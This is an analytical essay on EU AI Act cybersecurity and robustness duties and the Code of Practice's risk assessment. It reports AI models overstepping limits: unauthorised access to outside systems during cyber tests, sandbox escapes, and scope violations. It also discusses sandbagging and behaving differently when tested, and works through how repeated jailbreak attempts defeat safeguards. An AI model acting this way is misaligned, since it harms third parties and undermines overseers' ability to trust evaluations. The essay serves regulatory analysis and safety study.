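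The cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d) is better read as covering jailbreaks, because a narrower reading would give no effect to the words "circumvention of safety measures" in recital 115. There are two arguments against this. The Article protects the model, and a jailbreak leaves the model unchanged. The measures that recital 115 suggests also fit theft much better. They include securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, and controlling physical and digital access, none of which would stop a paying customer from jailbreaking the model with a prompt. But the recital offers these measures only as examples.

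This question matters less than it might seem, because if a jailbreak could lead to systemic harm, points (a) and (b) of Article 55(1) already oblige the provider to test for it and reduce the risk. The Code accordingly treats resistance to jailbreaks as a safety mitigation. According to a summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals, the Code's security measures are meant to prevent unauthorised releases, access and theft. Recital 115 groups all of these together, while the Code divides them between safety and security.

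### The older definition of cybersecurity

The Cybersecurity Act (Regulation 2019/881) had already defined cybersecurity in EU law as the "activities necessary to protect network and information systems", their users and other people affected by cyber threats. Nolte and colleagues explain that a cyber threat can be any circumstance, event or action that could damage or disrupt such systems or harm people. The definition covers both intentional and unintentional causes, so a fire in a data centre or an employee's mistaken upload would seem to qualify.

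Recital 115 includes accidental leakage, which fits the definition of cybersecurity in Regulation 2019/881 well. But that definition is broader than the duty in Article 55(1)(d), because it covers protecting people as well as computer systems. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital, for example, protecting the patients is part of cybersecurity under Regulation 2019/881. Under the AI Act, the provider's cybersecurity duty covers only its own model and infrastructure, so the danger to the hospital falls under the duty to mitigate systemic risks. The UK consultation on AI and cyber security made the same distinction.

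The older definition may not last. *The Cybersecurity Act 2*, a European Commission proposal from January 2026, would repeal and replace Regulation 2019/881.

### Robustness and cybersecurity in Article 15

Article 15 distinguishes accidents from attacks much more sharply. It binds only providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that decide university admissions or assess creditworthiness, and will not apply before December 2027.

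According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, robustness in paragraph 4 means that a system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. These may occur inside the system or in its surroundings, especially when it interacts with people or other systems. Providers can use measures such as backups and fail-safe plans. If a system continues to learn after its release, they must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs and distort later results.

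In paragraph 5, cybersecurity means that AI systems are resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Attackers might tamper with the training data (data poisoning) or with ready-made components used in training (model poisoning), feed the system inputs designed to make it fail (adversarial examples), or try to extract confidential information.

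Nolte and colleagues illustrate robustness with a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine. The new images look slightly different from those on which an AI system learned to make diagnoses, so the system makes more mistakes. An attacker could cause the same mistakes by deliberately changing a few pixels in an image, but preventing that is a matter of cybersecurity rather than robustness.

Nolte and colleagues argue that Article 15's robustness and cybersecurity requirements have the same goal, consistent performance, and differ only in the causes they address. Robustness protects against unintentional causes and cybersecurity against intentional ones. Article 15 thus follows the definition that separates safety from security by intent, but uses "robustness" where researchers often say "safety".

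Earlier policy documents treated attacks as a matter of robustness. In 2019, the Commission's expert group on AI published ethics guidelines that included resilience to attack under "technical robustness and safety" and didn't mention cybersecurity. The Commission's 2020 White Paper still listed attacks under robustness and accuracy. The Commission did not move them to cybersecurity until its first draft of the Act. Nolte and colleagues found that recital 27 still reflects the earlier approach, because it describes resistance to attempts to alter a system as part of technical robustness.

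A high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" to accidental faults (robustness), but only "resilient" to attacks (cybersecurity). Nolte and colleagues conclude that the standard for robustness is slightly stricter, perhaps because a provider has more control over its own errors than over other people's attacks. The small difference in wording is weak evidence for this, since Article 15(1) asks for an "appropriate" level of both. A clearer difference is that Article 15 requires organisational measures for robustness but mentions only technical solutions for cybersecurity. Recital 115, by contrast, suggests security policies and operational measures for models with systemic risk.

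The 2026 amendments added Article 42(3), under which a high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The rule already existed in the Cyber Resilience Act, and lawmakers repeated it to make it easier to find. It does not cover robustness or the separate duty in Article 55(1)(d), so a provider has to show compliance on those points in other ways.

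Nolte and colleagues object that Article 15 "artificially splits" the older concept of cybersecurity, which included accidents. They see a possible conflict because the AI Act lets a certificate under Regulation 2019/881 count towards compliance with Article 15, although the two laws define cybersecurity differently. The problem is real but probably small because, as they acknowledge, a certificate counts only as far as it covers the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. It would not excuse a provider from making its system robust.

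### Where the two articles differ

Nolte and colleagues give "cybersecurity" much the same meaning in Article 55 as in Article 15, that of protection against deliberate attack. They also list accidental leakage among "adversarial threats", which is hard to reconcile with their own distinction between intentional and unintentional causes. Recital 115 supports a broader meaning for Article 55, because it puts accidental leakage under cybersecurity. An employee who leaks the weights by mistake falls outside the wording of Article 15(5), since the employee isn't an unauthorised third party trying to alter anything.

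Jailbreaks by customers also fit Article 55 more easily than Article 15(5). Article 15(5) concerns "unauthorised third parties", and a customer is authorised to use the system, though not to bypass its safeguards. A court could decide that the customer becomes unauthorised when the attack begins, but this step is unnecessary under Article 55 because recital 115 doesn't specify who circumvents the safety measures.

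Articles 15 and 55 probably require the same level of cybersecurity. Article 15 calls for an "appropriate" level and Article 55 for an "adequate" one, and in English "adequate" might suggest a lower minimum. Nolte and colleagues consider this possibility because a general-purpose model has so many uses that its provider may find the risks harder to identify. But they point out that the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions each use the same word in both articles. All language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, so the English wording is weak evidence that the requirements differ.

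### The missing robustness duty

Nolte and colleagues also observe that Article 55 has no explicit counterpart to the robustness requirement in Article 15(4). They conclude that providers of general-purpose models have no duty to make them resilient to noisy data or unfamiliar conditions, although research shows that these cause problems for such models too. The Act doesn't explain the omission, but Nolte and colleagues suggest that it may result from the complicated political negotiations, because the Commission's first draft did not cover general-purpose models.

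The Act contains no explicit robustness requirement for general-purpose AI models, but Article 55(1)(a) and (b) can produce a similar duty indirectly. The Act's general definition of risk includes accidental harm. Recital 110 mentions major accidents and unintended problems of control, and lists reliability among the factors that affect systemic risk. Adversarial testing is only one part of the evaluation that point (a) requires. If unreliable behaviour could cause systemic harm, the provider must therefore look for it in evaluations and reduce the risk, even if nobody attacks the model.

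Suppose a very advanced model can run large parts of an electricity grid but sometimes misreads unusual sensor data. If these errors could black out several countries, and only the most advanced models can do such work, the fault is a source of systemic risk and the provider has to address it under Article 55(1)(b). The lack of a robustness requirement therefore makes little difference in this case.

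The difference between Article 55 and Article 15 matters considerably for smaller failures. For example, a model might rank university applicants less accurately when their documents are poorly scanned. This could be very unfair to the applicants, but it is unlikely to have a significant impact on the EU market, and weaker models may well make the same mistake. It would then not be a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and Article 55 would not require the provider to correct it. Once Article 15 applies, the company that sells the admissions tool will have to make the tool robust, which it could do by checking the quality of the scans or sending doubtful cases to a human. If somebody uses the model through an ordinary chatbot that doesn't count as high-risk, neither article requires robustness against such errors.

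Points (a) and (b) therefore cover failures that could cause systemic harm, but not other failures. Where these points and Article 15 both apply, their standards also differ. Article 15 requires a system to perform consistently throughout its life, and to be as resilient as possible even to faults that would harm only a few people. Article 55(1)(b) requires a provider to mitigate a risk, which it might do by restricting who can use the model or what they can use it for, without making the model more reliable.

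### Who decides what counts as a systemic risk

The term "systemic risk" is vague, which is a problem because so much depends on it. Nolte and colleagues report that other legal scholars have criticised the Act's terminology as imprecise and incoherent, and CSET made a related point that the duty to assess and mitigate risks is unclear. Article 3(65) doesn't quantify a "significant impact" or specify how many people or products a harm must reach to spread "at scale". The provider makes the initial assessment, so it is the first to interpret these terms, and a provider with a commercial interest in releasing its model could interpret them narrowly.

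For example, Recital 110 includes disinformation among the possible systemic risks. But small models can also write convincing false news stories, so a provider could argue that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models and therefore doesn't meet the definition. Another provider might argue that only its advanced model can run a whole disinformation campaign without human help, and include the risk. Both arguments are consistent with the wording of Article 3(65).

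The usual reply is that the Code supplies the missing content by specifying four risks that every signatory must assess. This largely answers the objection for those four risks at the companies that signed, but it does so less well for other risks and for companies that didn't sign. When lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, they described the legal effect of such codes as "limited" and removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that puts EU law into effect. The new Article 56(6) instead requires the Commission to assess whether a code covers the duties in Article 55 and to publish its assessment.

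A provider's interpretation of the Act is not final. The European Commission can challenge it when enforcing the Act, and has published guidelines on how it intends to apply the law to general-purpose models. These guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Vague wording also has an advantage, since lawmakers would struggle to keep a fixed list of dangers up to date. The list in recital 110 covers what international approaches had identified "so far", and the definition can cover new dangers without an amendment. This is a good reason to leave the list of risks open, but a weaker reason to leave "significant" and "at scale" without thresholds.

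### The terms compared

The table separates the cause of a harm from the purpose of an AI system because intent can matter to either. Its entry for cybersecurity in Article 55 is based on recital 115.

| Term | Provision | Whom it binds | Does intent matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk | Article 3(65) | Providers of models with systemic risk, through Article 55 | No: accidents and misuse both count |
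| Safety | Article 3(65) | The same providers, as an interest they must protect | No |
| Public security | Article 3(65) | The same providers, as an interest they must protect | No: a large enough accident can harm it |
| National security | Article 2(3) | Nobody: the Act excludes systems used exclusively for this purpose | Only the purpose of the system matters |
| Robustness | Article 15(4) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Yes: it concerns unintentional causes |
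| Cybersecurity of high-risk systems | Article 15(5) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Yes: it concerns deliberate attempts by unauthorised third parties |
| Cybersecurity of models | Article 55(1)(d) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Partly: it includes accidental leaks, because malicious people may exploit them |
| Cybersecurity in general EU law | Article 2(1) of Regulation 2019/881 | Nobody directly: it is a definition | No |

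## Assessing a risk when harm is accidental and when it is intended

Article 3(65) treats accidents and misuse alike, but a provider has to distinguish them when it assesses how a harm could happen and how likely it is. Someone who wants to cause harm will keep trying to get past a model's safeguards, whereas an accident may come from a tendency of the model that nobody has noticed. Under Commitments 2 to 4 of the Code, the provider identifies systemic risks of both kinds, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable.

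### Where intent enters the assessment

Under Commitment 2, the provider starts by listing possible risks to the five interests named in Article 3(65). The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives examples, including major accidents, damage to the environment, loss of privacy and the concentration of power. The provider then checks whether each risk meets the Act's definition and looks at characteristics that make it worse, such as how fast the harm could happen and how hard it would be to reverse. Another is whether "a small number of actors or events" could cause disproportionate harm, which would cover both a terrorist cell and a single software fault.

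Intent first matters when the provider considers the sources of a risk. Appendix 1.3 groups these sources into capabilities, propensities, and affordances and circumstances. The last group includes the number, capacity and motivation of malicious people who might misuse the model, and how vulnerable the model is to having its guardrails removed. The provider must also write scenarios for every risk it has identified. Each scenario describes how the harm would come about, so the provider has to decide whether anyone involved intends harm.

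That decision affects which evidence is useful under Commitment 3. To learn about misuse, a provider can search public forums and known malware for signs of how people use the model, and keep records of users who break its rules. Feedback from ordinary users and the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which users may not see, are more informative about unintended harm. The Code lists all these methods as examples but does not sort them by intent. It also requires open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for behaviour that nobody predicted. This testing matters most for accidents, because a provider cannot write a scenario about a tendency it does not know the model has.

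### The four specified risks

The table classifies the four risks that every signatory must assess. The classifications follow from the wording of Appendix 1.4, and the scenarios are illustrations.

| Specified risk | Accident or misuse? | Scenario without a malicious person | Scenario with a malicious person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Both | A laboratory follows a model's faulty instructions and releases a pathogen | A group uses a model to plan the release of a pathogen |
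| Loss of control | Mainly accident | A model pursues a goal nobody gave it and blocks attempts to shut it down | Someone trains a model to resist shutdown |
| Cyber offence | Mainly misuse | An AI agent breaks into other companies' systems to finish a harmless task | Criminals use a model to attack hospitals |
| Harmful manipulation | Mainly misuse | A model that learned to win arguments misleads millions of voters | A government uses a model to run a covert campaign |

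The first entry covers "attacks or accidents", so a provider that writes only attack scenarios leaves part of this risk unassessed. The sentence explaining the entry mentions only lower barriers for malicious actors and a greater impact from weapons or dangerous materials. This does not limit the assessment to attackers, because the sentence introduces these items with "including", which the Code's glossary defines as introducing a minimum that is open to additions.

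The description of loss of control lists properties and behaviour of the model, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in its goals, but does not mention malicious people. People could still bring about such properties and behaviour on purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses this possibility separately from accidental misalignment, and concludes that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

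AI models have broken into computers even when nobody meant any harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The Code's description of cyber offence refers to "enabling" large-scale attacks, which suggests that somebody else carries them out. The four cases were not large-scale attacks, but they show that a provider cannot assess cyber risks by studying criminals alone.

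The phrase "strategic distortion" of beliefs in the description of harmful manipulation also suggests a person with a plan. But the glossary defines deception as model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, which requires no human plan. Appendix 1.3 also lists a tendency to manipulate or deceive as a propensity of the model itself.

### Capabilities, propensities and people

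As a rule of thumb, misuse requires a capability and a malicious person, while unintended harm requires a capability and a propensity. For example, a model that can find weaknesses in software becomes dangerous if a criminal gains access to it, or if the model itself tends to break into systems whenever that would help it finish a task. In both cases, the model also needs an affordance, such as an internet connection, through which it can cause harm.

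Two Anthropic products built on the same model illustrate the difference. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is offered to organisations that apply for access to do beneficial work in those fields. Vetting customers affects how many malicious people can reach Mythos, the less restricted version, but it does not change the underlying model's propensities, which an honest customer could trigger as easily as anyone else.

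The rule of thumb has exceptions. A model's willingness to help with harmful requests is a propensity that affects misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than the other models in a set of tests of AI agents. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it applies in its products. A criminal would benefit from this tendency even if the model were no more capable than its predecessors.

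Unintended harm can also come from too little capability. The Code lists unreliable performance and a tendency to "hallucinate", or make things up, among the propensities. Among the other sources, it lists using a model for work that does not match its capabilities. A laboratory might trust a model because it is usually excellent at biology, and then act on a rare bad instruction. The risk would still be specific to advanced models if nobody would have relied on a weaker one for that work.

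For loss of control, these sources can form a single argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* makes separate claims about what models could do covertly, how likely they are to have undiscovered severe misalignment, and how far monitoring and other protections would limit the harm. Any one of these claims would rule out catastrophe if it were certain. None is, so the company has to combine them into an overall judgement. A misuse assessment would instead need estimates of how many people want to cause the harm, what they can do without the model, and how much the model adds.

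### Matching the attacker and the ordinary user

Evaluators use elicitation, the technical work of getting a model to show the full range of its abilities and behaviour. If a model refuses a tester's request for help with a nerve agent, the refusal doesn't show how much the model knows about the chemistry. Appendix 3.2 therefore requires evaluators to match the elicitation skills of the "misuse actors" in the relevant scenario. If the scenario involves a group that can fine-tune a model, testers must be able to fine-tune it too, or they will underestimate what that group could achieve.

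Evaluators must also test the model in conditions that match how the provider expects people to use it, including the same tools and scaffolding, the software that lets a model carry out a long task in steps. A model in a plain chat window cannot delete files or send payments, so a test there would miss any tendency to do so carelessly. Evaluators must consider both the products the provider plans and how companies already use similar models.

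Neither requirement can replace the other. If evaluators test only under ordinary conditions, a patient attacker may get far more out of the model than they did. If they use only an attacker's techniques, they don't learn how often the model misbehaves in normal work, which a provider needs to know to estimate the probability of an accident.

Anthropic assessed the risk of deliberate misuse when it tested Opus 5.5 for manipulation. The test scored how effectively a model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training, which did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. The result indicates what someone might achieve after removing the model's tendency to refuse, but not whether the ordinary version would manipulate anybody without being asked.

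After evaluations, the provider has to connect the results to harm in the world. The Code's term for this is "risk modelling", which means specifying the pathways through which a systemic risk could materialise. According to the Code's glossary, this is often called "threat modelling", but the Code doesn't use that term because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. It usually refers to asking who might attack a system, by what route and with what resources. A signatory must do something similar for theft under Commitment 6, but the pathways in a systemic risk assessment may not involve an attacker.

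Developers still use "threat" in a broader sense that includes accidents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* calls misalignment in high-stakes settings "Autonomy threat model 1", although misalignment usually involves no human adversary. This is harmless as long as everyone involved knows the broader meaning. A security specialist who joins the team and assumes that "threat" means only intended harm could leave out the accidental scenarios.

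### Why repeated attempts matter

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a safeguard fails on 1 in 10,000 harmful requests. If each request has the same probability *p* of getting through, and the result of one request does not affect the others, the probability of at least one failure in *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose a safeguard holds against each harmful request with probability 0.9999. If 100 people make such a request by accident, for instance because they do not realise that a chemistry question is dangerous, the safeguard holds all 100 times with probability 0.9999^100, or about 0.99. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 1%. If attackers make 30,000 deliberate attempts, that chance rises to about 95%, even though the safeguard is just as reliable on each attempt.

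The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attackers learn from their failures. If they find a style of request that gets through once in 1,000 times, they need only 3,000 attempts for the same 95% chance of getting through at least once. The original failure rate no longer matters once they find a style that always works, and they can share that style with others.

Dependence can also help the provider. If a filter always blocked most phrasings and always let through one in 10,000, an attacker who sent the same blocked phrasing 30,000 times would fail every time. To measure the real risk, testers therefore have to vary their requests as an attacker would.

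Rate limits reduce the number of attempts in a given period. At 100 attempts a day, the attackers would need 300 days to make 30,000, and their chance of success in the first 30 days would be about 26%. The provider can use the time to notice them and repair the weakness. If the provider bans each account after 100 attempts, an account has about a 1% chance of success, and the attackers need 300 accounts for a 95% chance overall. Bans help much less if new accounts are free and the provider cannot tell that the same people are behind them.

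A single failure may also not be enough to cause harm. If the attackers need five separate answers to complete a project, the chance of at least five failures in 30,000 attempts is only about 18%. The expected number of failures is three in either case, but attackers need more failures to complete a project with more steps.

The number of uses matters for accidents as well as misuse. A popular model handles far more honest tasks than attacks, so a propensity the model rarely shows can cause an accident even if every user means well. But an attacker who gets a dangerous answer will use it and come back for more, while an honest user may ignore it or report it.

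### Testing for misuse: biological research

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and discusses an evaluation from Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Mythos 5.2, which examined the model's help with advanced biological research. Teams used the model to produce research reports in two scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Graders scored the reports on criteria that included whether the plans were feasible, and estimated how long people would have needed to reproduce the reports without the model.

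The graders estimated 15 working days, up from 8.4 for submissions that teams produced with Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of the 16 in the other scenario, said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at literature reviews and computational analysis but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

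Based on this and other evidence, Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2, its tier for helping to create novel chemical and biological weapons. A lower tier, CB-1, covers known weapons. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but objected that nobody outside the company knows what result would have changed it. He also doubted that the method would detect the decisive improvement before it happened.

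The design has other limits. A team of bacteriophage experts wrote the highest-rated report, so the exercise shows more about what a model adds to expertise than about what a novice could do with it. A study of novices would have to compare their success at the same task with and without the model. The estimates of time saved also depend on participants' judgements of how long the work would have taken without the model, and people who have just relied on a tool may overrate how much they needed it. Finally, a good written research plan does not show whether the people who wrote it could carry it out.

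### Testing a propensity: escaping a sandbox

In the same month, Anthropic published results on whether Mythos 5.2 stays within its working environment. The company placed the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an AI agent away from other systems. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

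This test involves no attacker. The weakened sandbox is an affordance, and the test measures whether the model uses it. The fall from 39% probably reflects a change in what the model tends to do rather than a loss of ability, because Anthropic considers Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is too small to mean much.

The probability of an escape in ordinary use could be far lower than the 3.1% share of scenarios, because most real tasks offer no open way out of the sandbox and most real sandboxes are stronger. But 3.1% would be a high rate if it did carry over to ordinary use. By the formula above, a model that crossed the boundary in 3.1% of tasks would have about a 96% probability of doing so at least once in 100 independent tasks.

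An evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute shows how much the setting matters. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had switched on internet access, as was then its standard practice, and the safeguards against cyber misuse were off. In 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. This figure is not comparable with the 39%, because the tasks and the definitions of a violation differ. But the test, which was run by another organisation, does confirm that Mythos 5 tended to overstep its boundaries.

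The problem persisted in the next version, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reported that an outside tester saw the model exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files it should not have reached, and rated the incident low in severity.

### Models that recognise a test

Both kinds of evaluation become less reliable if a model can detect that it is being tested. In a misuse evaluation, a model might hide a dangerous capability by deliberately performing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In a propensity evaluation, it might behave well only because it detects that it is being observed. The Code's definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and underperforming, and Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to minimise the risk that a model deceives them in this way.

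Suspicion of being tested appeared in Mythos 5.2's outputs more often than in those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states during simulated situations. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice.

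Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from Anthropic's system card, as reported in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post argues that the card gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The objection is sound, because if awareness affects a choice in 43% of cases, a reader needs to know whether the model would have chosen something worse without that awareness.

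The 43% comes from a general audit of behaviour, not the sandbox tests. It therefore cannot show that the 3.1% is too low, but it is a reason to treat that figure with caution. Evaluators could check more directly by running the same scenarios while suppressing or strengthening the model's belief that it is in a test. If the results stayed the same, that belief would not be distorting the evaluation. Anthropic aims for this result in its guidance for Claude, which tells the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

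Awareness of being tested might also make a model behave worse. In the four cybersecurity incidents described above, the models had been told that they were working in a simulation. A model that believes this may attack a system it would otherwise leave alone, because it assumes that no real organisation will be harmed. The test would then overestimate the danger in normal use, and would itself be more dangerous if the system turned out to be real.

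Misuse evaluators can partly counter sandbagging by fine-tuning the model on the task or pairing it with skilled people. If it then does much better, they have found ability that it had not shown. Evaluators have no equally good remedy when they measure a propensity, because they want to know what the model does without such intervention. Its awareness of the test is also part of the behaviour they are trying to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes.

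### Risk tiers and safety margins

Commitment 4 requires providers to set tiers in advance and use them to judge whether a risk is acceptable. Tiers are compulsory for the four specified risks. They must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. CB-2 meets this last condition for Mythos 5.2. It is less clearly measurable, since Mowshowitz complains that outsiders cannot tell which result would trigger it. A company can reasonably weigh several kinds of evidence instead of relying on one score, but it should explain in advance what combination would trigger the tier.

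The Code requires providers to define tiers in terms of capabilities and allows them to add propensities. Defining tiers by capability works well for misuse, because a provider can test what the model would let malicious people do, even though it cannot measure how many such people there will be next year. For loss of control, a tier based only on capability shows whether a model could escape human control, but not whether it would try.

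There is still a good argument for starting with capability. A model that cannot evade its overseers poses little danger of loss of control, whatever its tendencies. Capability tests are also harder to distort than propensity tests, for the reasons given above. Once a model passes such a capability tier, however, the provider can no longer rely on the model's weakness and has to produce convincing evidence about its behaviour or about the measures that would contain it. If the provider then left propensities out of its assessment, it would have no basis for estimating the probability of harm.

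The provider also has to add a safety margin, because its estimates may be wrong. Suppose a tier begins when a model can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and the model completes 40%. If later work has usually raised such scores by 15 percentage points, the provider should treat the tier as reached. The Code's reasons for a margin include improvements in capability after the assessment and evaluators' failure to elicit everything a model can do.

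It also includes the possibility that something circumvents, deactivates or subverts the mitigations. The wording does not specify whether a person or the model does this, so the margin has to cover both. However, a wider margin can block more harmless requests. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5, it temporarily chose a wider margin against jailbreaks in its cyber safeguards while it worked to reduce the number of harmless requests they blocked by mistake.

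### One decision and one chain of responsibility

The provider must find each risk acceptable, and the overall systemic risk as well. A company might accept a 1.2% chance of catastrophe from any single risk and a 1.5% chance overall. If its model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by accident and an independent 1% chance of causing one through misuse, two separate decisions would approve it, because each risk is below 1.2%. But the combined chance is almost 2%, so the model fails the overall test.

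A single decision also fits the choice the company faces, since it cannot release a model to honest users because the accident risk is acceptable and withhold it from everyone else because the misuse risk is not. The Code applies the same test to developing a model and using it internally, before any customer has access. At that stage, outsiders can misuse the model only if they get hold of it, but an accident or a loss of control could already happen inside the company.

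Commitment 8 assigns responsibility in the same way, by function and without regard to intent. It distinguishes four functions:

- Oversight: a committee of the board, or another independent body, supervises how the company manages systemic risk.
- Ownership: executives in charge of research or products manage the risks that their work creates, and the response to serious incidents.
- Support and monitoring: another executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps with the assessments and checks them.
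- Assurance: internal auditors, with outside help where appropriate, report to the board on whether the arrangements are adequate.

A company that follows this structure counts as meeting the requirement to define responsibilities, but it may choose a different structure. Smaller companies can use a simpler version. The executive who monitors risk must not also run research or products. This separation matters because the owners of the risk have the most to gain from a release. The company must give everyone in the chain enough staff, money, information and computing power, and should not retaliate against employees who report systemic risks to the authorities.

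A company can still have one team for misuse and another for accidents. The executives responsible for the risk can delegate work to specialists, and under Appendix 3, evaluators are expected to know the particular risk they are testing. But both teams' findings have to reach the same executives. If the misuse team wants to give outside researchers a version of the model without safeguards, and the accident team fears what that version might do with internet access, someone needs the authority to decide.

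## Safety mitigations: limiting what a model does, for careless and malicious users alike

A provider that finds a risk unacceptable can change how its model behaves or restrict who may use it. Both are safety mitigations under Commitment 5 of the Code. The commitment's only measure, Measure 5.1 in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to implement appropriate mitigations, which must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and to take into account how it releases the model. The measure lists eight optional examples. The provider must describe every safety mitigation in its Model Report, explain how the mitigations meet Measure 5.1 and disclose their limitations. For example, training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to spot.

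### The eight examples

The table groups the examples by the problem they mainly address. This grouping is an interpretation, since the Code does not sort them by accident and misuse.

| Example in Measure 5.1 | Main target | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the training data | Unintended behaviour | The model does not learn bad tendencies from the data |
| Emerging techniques, such as making a model's reasoning transparent | Unintended behaviour | Overseers can notice a goal that nobody gave the model |
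| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | Misuse | A filter blocks a dangerous request or answer |
| Changing the model's behaviour, for instance by training it to refuse | Misuse | The model itself turns the request down |
| Staging access, for instance by starting with vetted users | Misuse | Fewer malicious people reach the model |
| Tools that other companies can use to reduce the risk | Both | A company that builds on the model can add its own checks |
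| Quantitative guarantees about behaviour | Both | The provider can show that a harmful behaviour stays below a stated probability |
| Techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents, such as identification and incident monitoring | Both | Investigators can trace an action to an agent, whatever caused it |

The first two rows concern a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. A chain of thought is unfaithful if it does not reflect what produced the answer, so an overseer learns little from reading it. The Code lists unfaithful reasoning as an example of a tendency that bad training data might cause. Readable reasoning matters most for detecting unintended behaviour, because a model's own unwanted goal may show only in its reasoning, whereas a criminal's purpose often shows in the request.

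Several of these mitigations could guard against both accidents and misuse. A developer could leave papers on dangerous pathogens out of the training data, which would hinder misuse. A filter that blocks a wrong drug dose protects an honest patient. Opening access gradually gives the provider time to discover accidents as well as abuse.

### Why refusing an attacker counts as safety

If someone who wants to poison people asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent and it refuses, the refusal is a security measure under the definition by intent, because it protects against deliberate harm. The Code classifies it as a safety mitigation, along with resistance to jailbreaks and to fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals, both of which Measure 5.1 mentions.

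Commitment 6, on security mitigations, covers only risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". The would-be poisoner needs none of these, because they have an ordinary account and don't take the weights. Refusals, filters and vetting probably count as safety mitigations because refusals and filters act on the model's behaviour, and vetting acts on lawful access to it. Security mitigations keep out people who have no right of access.

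The Code states the scope of the two commitments but does not explain the division, so this reason for it is an inference. The glossary only refers readers to Commitments 5 and 6. The drafting history offers some support. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) already had separate commitments for safety and security, and confined security to unauthorised access to unreleased weights and related assets such as training code. The drafters also wrote in their drafting plan that measures "might need to differentiate between intentional and unintentional risks". They did not use that distinction to divide the mitigations, possibly because a provider rarely knows what a user intends.

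*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, cites recital 114 of the Act for Commitment 5, on safety, and recitals 114 and 115 for Commitment 6, on security. Recital 115 seems to cover jailbreaks, but the Code puts the defences against them under safety. This leaves no gap for signatories, who have to carry out both commitments.

Restricting access to a model's weights can be a safety mitigation as well as a security one. Not publishing the weights at first is one of the Code's examples of staged access, which is a safety mitigation, while encrypting them so that an intruder can't read them falls under security.

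Whether a mitigation is classified as safety or security affects what a provider must do. Under Commitment 6, on security, the provider must specify which attackers its security is meant to withstand. Commitment 5, on safety, has no such requirement, so "sufficiently robust" is not tied to any attacker's skill, time or budget. But unlike Commitment 5, Commitment 6 exempts a model if a more capable one is already available for download.

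### Testing safeguards under attack

Appendix 3.3 requires providers to test their safety mitigations, and the effort depends on how much the provider relies on them. If a model lacks the chemical knowledge to help anyone make a nerve agent, its refusals hardly matter and a light test may be enough. If the model has that knowledge, and the provider considers the risk acceptable only because a filter blocks the answers, the filter needs a thorough test that includes jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks where these are possible.

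Testers have to check that a mitigation works as planned, for example that the filter runs in every product that contains the model. They also have to consider how far the mitigation has failed or could fail under attack, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. For example, attackers may find a way around a filter months after release, once they have had time to study it. If safeguards become materially less effective, the provider may have to reassess its whole risk framework, even if the model has not changed.

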